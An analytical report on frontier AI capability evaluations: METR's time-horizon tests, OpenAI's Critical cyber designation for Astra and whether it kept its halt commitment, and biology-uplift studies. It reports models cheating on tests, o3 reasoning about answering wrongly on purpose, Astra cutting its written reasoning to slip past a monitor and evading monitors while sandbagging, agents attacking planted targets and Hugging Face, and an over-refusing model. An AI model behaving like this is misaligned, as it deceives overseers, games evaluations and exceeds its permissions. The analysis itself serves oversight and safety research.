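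None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. A cheat can also be evidence of a different ability. An agent that gets to hidden source code has shown some skill at getting past barriers, which matters for a cyber threshold, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the assigned programming. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

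METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump, and some of the scores came from the company under evaluation. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

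### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for comparing models when every strong model does well on it. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created a widely used programming test, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% when a new test appears, and that a test is useless from the start if they already score 80%. Because strong models all score near the top of such a test, a developer can't use it to show that a new model is weaker than an old one or to warn that a model has reached a higher level of ability.

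METR's time-horizon tasks were reaching this point before the trouble with cheating. The Decoder reports that METR could place Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours", a range in which METR considers its measurements unstable. In November METR replaced its plot with an updated version. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new plot along with evidence about AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer ones, with estimated human times. Estimates are an understandable compromise, since timing people on a month-long task takes a month, but they add another source of error.

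The update also includes tasks that a program cannot grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America. A developer that tested only programming could therefore overestimate how close a model was to doing research without people. But adding tasks like these makes the verdict depend more on human graders, who are slow and may disagree.

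### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues quote reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another log, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Its score would have been the same if it had never considered underperforming, which is why Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to read logs as well as count successes.

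METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show "substantial situational awareness". A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so this doesn't show that the model hid its abilities, and the cheating that METR recorded would tend to raise its score. If a model does hide its abilities, which is called sandbagging, OpenAI's framework calls for an elicitation method that overcomes it or a conservative upper bound based on results without sandbagging. Both remedies require testers to notice that something is wrong.

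The best clue at present is often the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI points out that monitors can catch a model more easily if it writes down its intention to cheat. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so overt, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. OpenAI had also not trained against the chain of thought, which reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

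If a future model shows far fewer signs of bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR says outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell real improvement from concealment, and that an ordinary test before release cannot provide that access. This is its answer to the possible objection that no test result could reassure METR, since bad results are also grounds for concern.

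### From test tasks to real harm

Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to what happens outside the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a test built from real programming problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam blames testers' preference for tasks that a computer can mark, which tend to be neater than real work. He compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and finds that the length of real tasks completed at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. His comparison relies on data from OpenAI and Google and includes little or none from Anthropic.

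This objection is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for office work, because an attacker doesn't need code that a maintainer would accept. A badly written program that works once may be enough. Still, a neat test may overstate the danger, since real networks and laboratories are messy for attackers too.

Tests can also understate the danger if they examine abilities one at a time, an objection *ANCHOR* raised to earlier work. *ANCHOR* started with 5,770 American court opinions and derived 836 tasks from the crimes they describe, rather than inventing scenarios. All eight models in the study eventually complied under persistent pressure from a simulated malicious user. However, a language model imitated the email, databases and other tools, so the agents faced no real obstacles such as a bank querying a payment or a victim becoming suspicious. AI judges also estimated the harm. The study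 is therefore better evidence of what agents will agree to attempt than of what they could carry out.

The Frontier Model Forum's threat simulations test more directly whether steps can be combined, because participants have to complete a whole sequence of them. The simulations need realistic conditions, safe substitutes for the dangerous parts and enough participants to detect an effect. For software, simulated networks such as the British government's can provide a similar test, while ExploitBench covers the narrower task of exploiting flaws.

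For AI research, investigators can look for the real effect instead of a proxy, because the work already happens inside AI companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal access. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

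Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A doubling of speed supports that conclusion fairly well, but an increase to 1.3 times, the lower end of METR's interval, would be hard to call dramatic.

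## Operating software: thresholds for cyberattack

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, and they call a program or input that takes advantage of it an exploit. A serious break-in usually takes several steps. Attackers get onto one machine, gain an administrator's rights there and then move on to the machines they care about.

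Tests of cyberattack capability can be more realistic than tests involving biological weapons, because an agent can attack an exact copy of a real program on an isolated computer without hurting anyone. Even so, whether a model meets a threshold can depend on how the developer interprets a few words in the threshold's definition. In September 2026, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put at that level.

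### OpenAI's two levels

A model reaches the High level in OpenAI's framework if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. The main concern is volume, because if an agent can do the work of a skilled attacker, a small gang can attack far more organisations than its members could attack on their own.

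There are also two routes to the Critical level. On the first, a model with tools finds zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and so unpatched) and builds "functional" exploits for them. It must do this without human intervention, for flaws "of all severity levels", in "many hardened real-world critical systems". On the second, the model devises new attack strategies and carries them out from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI fears that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

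The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's compliance document, repeats both sentences in its three cyber tiers and adds examples. Some of the examples are surprisingly lenient. Tier 1, for instance, includes help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations, as long as the methods are already known. Tier 2 corresponds to High, but its examples include "technical novelty" and long, stealthy campaigns, which the High sentence doesn't mention. A model that ran old attacks on an enormous scale would therefore fairly clearly meet the High sentence but only partly match the Tier 2 examples.

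### What the Critical wording demands

Neither document defines "hardened", although the High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and the Critical threshold just to "hardened" ones. The term most naturally describes a system that its owner actively protects and keeps up to date. Good evidence would be a successful attack on the current release of a product, in its normal configuration, with every protective feature switched on. A successful attack on an old version, or on one component removed from its usual protection, would not be enough. For a company network, hardening should also include people who watch for intruders and respond.

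An exploit is "functional" if it achieves its effect on the real target. Making a program crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine, and getting from a crash to control can take most of the effort. "Functional" is the easiest of the terms to check, because a tester can run the finished exploit several times on a clean copy of the target.

It is harder to establish that a model can attack "many" hardened systems. Twenty flaws in one browser count as evidence about only one system, so the tests should cover different kinds of software, and the tester should choose the targets in advance. Succeeding on two systems out of two would prove little about the rest, because a model with a success rate of only 22% across all hardened systems would succeed on both of two randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time.

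Somebody has to set the agent's goal, but "without human intervention" should mean that nobody then gives it hints, corrects it or chooses where it looks. The evidence for this would be a complete log of people's messages to the agent. The phrase seems compatible with a supervisor who only watches for danger and can stop the run, since that doesn't help the agent succeed.

When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it gave a plainer summary of the threshold that is easier to satisfy than the original. The summary refers to "many well-protected systems", leaving out "critical" and "all severity levels". It also requires only that no person be "guiding each step", which would still allow someone to intervene by redirecting the agent once a day.

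### Long attacks on simulated networks

The second route to Critical depends more on carrying a long attack through to the end than on finding a flaw. AISI, the British government institute, tests this ability with a simulated network attack of 32 steps that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

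Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, as the same numbers did in the earlier example. But the length of the attack makes even a 30% success rate impressive. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that they are independent and that one failure ends the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *q*³². A 30% completion rate then requires

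*q* = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963.

Raising *q*, the reliability of a single step, from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%, so small gains in reliability can look like a sudden jump on a long attack. This calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attack, which is too strict for agents that can notice a mistake and try again. Their true reliability on single steps may therefore be lower than the calculation implies.

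Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and others, found an improvement of about this size between two OpenAI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long offensive tasks, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra. In Irregular's tests of single skills, Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection.

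That weakness is relevant to the word "hardened" in the threshold. A simulation can show that an agent can chain many steps together, but a real bank or power company may cut off an intruder halfway through. The evasion score suggests that Astra would do noticeably worse against alert defenders than its other scores imply.

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber safeguards in February 2026 and first rated a model Critical about seven months later, which gives a rough idea of the pace of progress.

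### A perfect score and a harder test

The most quoted evidence about Astra is its 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes as saturated. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code, a short description and the official fix, and must write a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the test runs the engine alone, not a complete browser with all its defences.

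The scoring is also generous. The agent gets five attempts at each flaw, and one full success in five earns full credit. Suppose that every attempt at every flaw has the same chance of success *p*, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect score is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)⁵)⁴¹,

which reaches 50% when *p* is about 0.56. A model that failed almost half its attempts could therefore quite easily score 100%. That's still a remarkable ability, and an attacker can usually retry, but a perfect score doesn't mean the model never failed.

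A more serious problem is that Astra's training data may have included the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different historical flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI accepts that such exposure may have inflated the results.

The company therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of the launch figures, gives Astra 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. The drop from 100% reflects a change in scoring as well as any effect of memory, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success, while the older score includes credit for partial progress and combines five attempts. During the test Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These are better evidence than the perfect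 score for judging the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws.

The other tests point the same way. In the table, the ExploitGym figures come from noze and the rest from the system card.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how privately written programs operate without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
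| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 pieces of software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 | 1 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges | 86 | 34 |

Sandbox Bench is relevant to OpenAI's own safety as well as its customers'. All but one of the software flaws it covers were unknown to the software's maintainers, and the targets include programs that control a system's outgoing traffic. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components alone, because containers and virtual machines surround them. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a single barrier around a model like Astra.

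### Two hardened targets

OpenAI's strongest evidence comes from long tests supervised by its own experts. The experts chose a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and memory. Astra received source code, ordinary research tools, web access and a goal, and could run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

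Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's security features. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in less than 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the products' names and reported the flaws to the companies or groups that maintain the products.

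These tests fully meet the "functional" requirement, and the second browser attack meets "hardened" on any sensible reading. The case for "without human intervention" is good but slightly weaker, because a person noticed that the first target was too easy and told the agent to try a harder one. This gave Astra no technical help, but an agent working alone might have stopped at the easier target. The operating-system attack also assumed that the attacker already had an account on the machine, and in both tests Astra had source code that attackers of many commercial systems would lack.

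The evidence is weakest on the word "many". Two systems are too few, so OpenAI also needs the wider evidence from FrontierCyber, where Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's assessment of that evidence was mixed. It observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved.

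OpenAI and Irregular seem to disagree about hardened targets, but their tests differed. Irregular reported working without public internet access, while OpenAI's test allowed web access, dozens of agents and more than a day of work. The two may also define "fully hardened" differently. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, although its plain-language summary follows the first.

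The published evidence therefore falls somewhat short of a strict reading of the definition of Critical. OpenAI was still right to apply the label. If Astra was slightly below the threshold, the label caused some delay and extra computing, whereas wrongly withholding it could have put a catastrophic tool on sale with ordinary safeguards. OpenAI also treats any test result as a lower bound, so success on two difficult targets makes success on others fairly likely.

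### From "cannot rule out" to release

The designation took less than four weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent.

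On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and the company moved safety research to the new secure environments first. Its monitoring system was to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

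Press reports differed on how firm the finding was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the model "may have reached" the threshold, which is closer to OpenAI's own statement.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same post, that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate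 work for everyone else.

### Whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether it kept that promise depends on when the duty began and what counts as a halt.

If the duty began on 7 August, OpenAI did not fully comply, because some Astra training and evaluation continued throughout August under the new controls. There is a fair argument for the earlier date. The Frontier Governance Framework reports that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "out of an abundance of caution". Applying the same practice to the halt would have meant stopping all development of Astra until the new standard existed.

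If the duty began on 1 September, OpenAI's position is stronger, because it had put new requirements in place by then. But on this reading the commitment had almost no effect, because the formal finding came four days after the largest run had restarted and two days before the release, and did not interrupt anything. A company that can choose when to make a finding can also delay it until its safeguards are ready.

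The two-week pause is not clear evidence of compliance either. According to the post of 1 September, the pause came after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and its purpose was to harden the training systems. But in August the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The delay to the largest run fits the commitment better, because OpenAI held back that run, which was for future versions of Astra, until stricter requirements were in place.

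It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever "specified" a Critical standard. A passage in the September post requires safeguards for critical capabilities to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and to be able to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These are goals rather than a standard that an outsider could check, because the passage gives no success rate or maximum delay. OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report may contain such figures, but the company publishes only a summary of it.

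Critics had expected this difficulty. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Astra arrived before the promised update to the framework, so OpenAI had to write its rules for the most dangerous models while training one and preparing to sell it.

On balance, OpenAI followed the purpose of the commitment better than its wording. It accepted burdens such as delays and expensive monitoring. But it decided for itself which work was safe enough to continue, a choice that a promise to halt is supposed to remove.

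### The case that the safeguards suffice

OpenAI's argument for release has one part about malicious users and another about harmful actions that Astra might take on its own. The system card lists the disasters OpenAI considered, including an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". Losses from such an intrusion could be well below the framework's minimum of hundreds of billions of dollars, so OpenAI planned for smaller losses than its definition required.

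The company uses several defenses against malicious users. Astra refuses dangerous requests, separate programs check for abuse, and the company sets stricter limits on accounts that seem risky. In tests with prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a large improvement, but it would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice, repeated attempts make detection more likely, and one answer rarely completes an attack. The argument therefore depends on the other layers, and above all on whether OpenAI can connect harmless-looking requests across sessions and accounts.

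OpenAI tested Astra's own behaviour by placing tempting targets in the system surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. An agent could attack these targets instead of solving its task, much as happened at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Astra may also behave better when it recognises a test.

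Monitoring is supposed to catch attacks that a model's good behaviour doesn't prevent, but the evidence on monitoring is less reassuring. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating material in it. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor could read its reasoning. Astra then wrote far less reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack.

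This experiment partly supports OpenAI's case, because its deployed monitors examine actions as well as reasoning, but other results are less favourable. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor of its reasoning detected less than 11% of the affected answers, and the first stage of the production monitoring system detected almost none. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. This matters little for Astra's cyber rating, which is already at the top level, but it weakens any future claim that a model is safely below a threshold.

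AISI also examined Astra before release and judged that the model's abilities could let it evade monitoring. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra could actually do so. Neither the monitors' failures under instruction nor Astra's good behaviour in the planted-target tests establishes how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's case is reasonable for a supervised release with restricted cyber access, but it would be much weaker if anyone could use Astra's full abilities.

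### The revision that had not appeared

OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin reported that the company thought the old version no longer fitted the systems it was building. The system card of 3 September still used the two Critical conditions from 2025 to assess Astra.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, gives the best indication of what may replace them. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, but proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

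Such a rule would require the company to justify further training from the start. This would remove one weakness of the present commitment, under which the duty begins only after a finding that the company can make early or late. The rule's value would still depend on who judges the justification and whether a poor one stops the training run.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by late November. On 9 November, the newest entries on its *Safety* page included a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and the release of GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These practices go beyond the 2025 framework in some respects, but OpenAI can change them without amending any published commitment.

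## Operating biological tools: thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

An agent can attack a computer on its own, but a biological or chemical weapon is a physical substance that has to be made. The maker might be a novice with little laboratory experience, a specialist with decades of it or, eventually, machines under an agent's control. Developers' thresholds treat these cases as separate abilities. Researchers have tested the novice case in a real laboratory, but the evidence on the other two is mostly indirect.

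### Three abilities and their levels

The lowest thresholds concern novices who want to make a known kind of weapon. OpenAI calls this level High, and Anthropic's nearest equivalent is CB-1 (CB stands for chemical and biological). According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background.

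These two sentences cover slightly different sets of models. OpenAI's covers only creating the threat, so a model that could help a novice make a weapon but not use it could reach High without reaching CB-1. Anthropic's includes the scale of the harm, which OpenAI defines separately, but has no baseline such as the tools of 2021.

The next ability is helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat. OpenAI places this at Critical if the result is a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as a new agent comparable to those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Agents in that category spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. OpenAI thinks a new agent of this kind could cause millions of deaths. Anthropic's level for novel weapons is CB-2.

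Only OpenAI has a separate condition for a model that does the work itself. This condition, the second route to Critical described earlier, covers the "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a biological threat without human intervention. It doesn't mention chemical threats, so an agent that made a known chemical weapon from start to finish would not meet it as written, although the agent would almost certainly count as High.

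| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help a novice make a known weapon | High | CB-1 |
| Help an expert develop a new weapon | Critical | CB-2, if the model can stand in for leading specialists |
| Complete the whole cycle with equipment and no human | Critical, for biological threats only | No separate level: presumably CB-1 or CB-2, depending on the weapon |

The qualification in the CB-2 row comes from a change in version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, paraphrases both versions. The earlier threshold focused on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new one, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

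Anthropic describes this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas, but Anthropic's August Risk Report lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. The new wording appears to set a higher threshold. A model that cut a good team's work from two years to one would have assisted the team without replacing anyone.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The most direct test of what novices can do took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers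 that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and safety training but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

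The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as exact, the true rate with models could be anywhere from

0.24 × 6.6% ≈ 1.6% to 2.62 × 6.6% ≈ 17%.

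The trial therefore can't rule out a large drop in success or a rise to more than double. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial lost most of its power. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the change only about 36% of the time.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI assistance multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They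 chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as those of participants without models. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

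It is unclear whether a real attempt would be easier or harder than the trial. The participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and no agent or specialised software to help them.

### The same models on a screen

A second study from the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without a model. Participants had up to 13 hours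 for the longest tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which weakens the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't making full use of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

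Both studies gave participants o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 series, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the gap. The laboratory trial's interval ends at 2.62 and the computer study's starts at 2.63, but they aren't strictly comparable because the first is for a ratio of completion rates and the second is for a ratio of accuracy. Still, a fourfold gain in the laboratory would have been well outside the trial's interval. More accurate answers on a computer evidently don't lead to a similar increase in completed laboratory work.

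This gap matters because the High and CB-1 thresholds both concern making a weapon rather than answering questions about one. A developer that relied only on written tests would probably overestimate how much its model helps novices.

The results are also out of date. The newest model in the laboratory trial was Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the trial's last week. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic now says its older models, including Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work. The trial therefore can't show that a model from late 2026 would help novices as little as the tested models did.

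### A precautionary High

OpenAI had to decide how to treat such a model before the results of either study were available. In June 2025 OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* predicted that upcoming models would reach High. It described access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, but "not absolute". The next month the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry.

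OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

Waiting for better evidence would not have settled the question quickly, because the results of that summer's laboratory trial came out seven months after the launch. Even then, the results could not distinguish no effect from a doubling, so they would have been a poor reason to remove the safeguards. However, a precautionary label gives outsiders little information. A model "treated as High" may be far above the threshold or somewhat below it, and later models can inherit the label without anyone finding out which.

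### Why Claude Opus 5.5 is at CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says the company treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The company had already concluded that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed CB-1. *CB Threat Models* gives the reason: the model provides specific, actionable information that "saves even experts substantial time". This evidence doesn't quite fit a threshold about people with basic training, because saving an expert's time doesn't show that a beginner would succeed, but it does make it harder to argue that the model has nothing to offer a beginner.

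Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict for Opus 5.5 on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. It found that the two models differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human expertise. Any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore carries over to Opus 5.5.

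Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the June system card that also covers Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might have met the older description of CB-2, which focused on help for expert-backed teams, but the newer description also requires the model to substitute for the world's best specialists. In September, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 and again placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

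MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, objects to how much Anthropic relies on tests that people have to run. As far as the group knows, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026. In that test, a model had to design RNA sequences, presumably without being shown how the grader scored them. The objection has some force because Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards only three weeks apart, and studies with human experts are slow. If Anthropic keeps releasing models at that pace, comparing each model with the last one may become the usual method, even though it is weakest when abilities are rising.

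Anthropic's safeguards go further than its verdict requires. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, because the model was refusing too much harmless work. Fable 5 still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A company worried only about novices could let professional virologists ask more. The wider restriction, which mostly burdens legitimate researchers, makes sense if Anthropic thinks its models are close to CB-2.

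### Scientists who asked for help

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. In each, working scientists who already had laboratory skills used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the users intended harm. Anthropic also found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

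One scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus to see whether it became more dangerous. Such work can support vaccine development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic grew more concerned when it found signs that the research was for a military body, and that users in these cases had hidden the purpose of their work. This doesn't prove that anyone was working on a weapon, because the Biological Weapons Convention permits research for protective purposes, and a scientist might hide the purpose just to keep the model from refusing.

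The cases are weak evidence of how much the models helped, because nobody compared the scientists' progress with what they would have managed without a model. Only one case in the wider misuse report, about copying a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The scientists' cases do show that professionals as well as novices seek this kind of help, and a professional does not need a model to teach basic laboratory technique.

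### Tools that design proteins and genomes

An expert may get more from specialised software, such as a biological design tool, than from a chatbot. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data instead of ordinary text to propose or predict proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. Evo, a genome model from the Arc Institute and Stanford University, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, and can write new sequences the same way.

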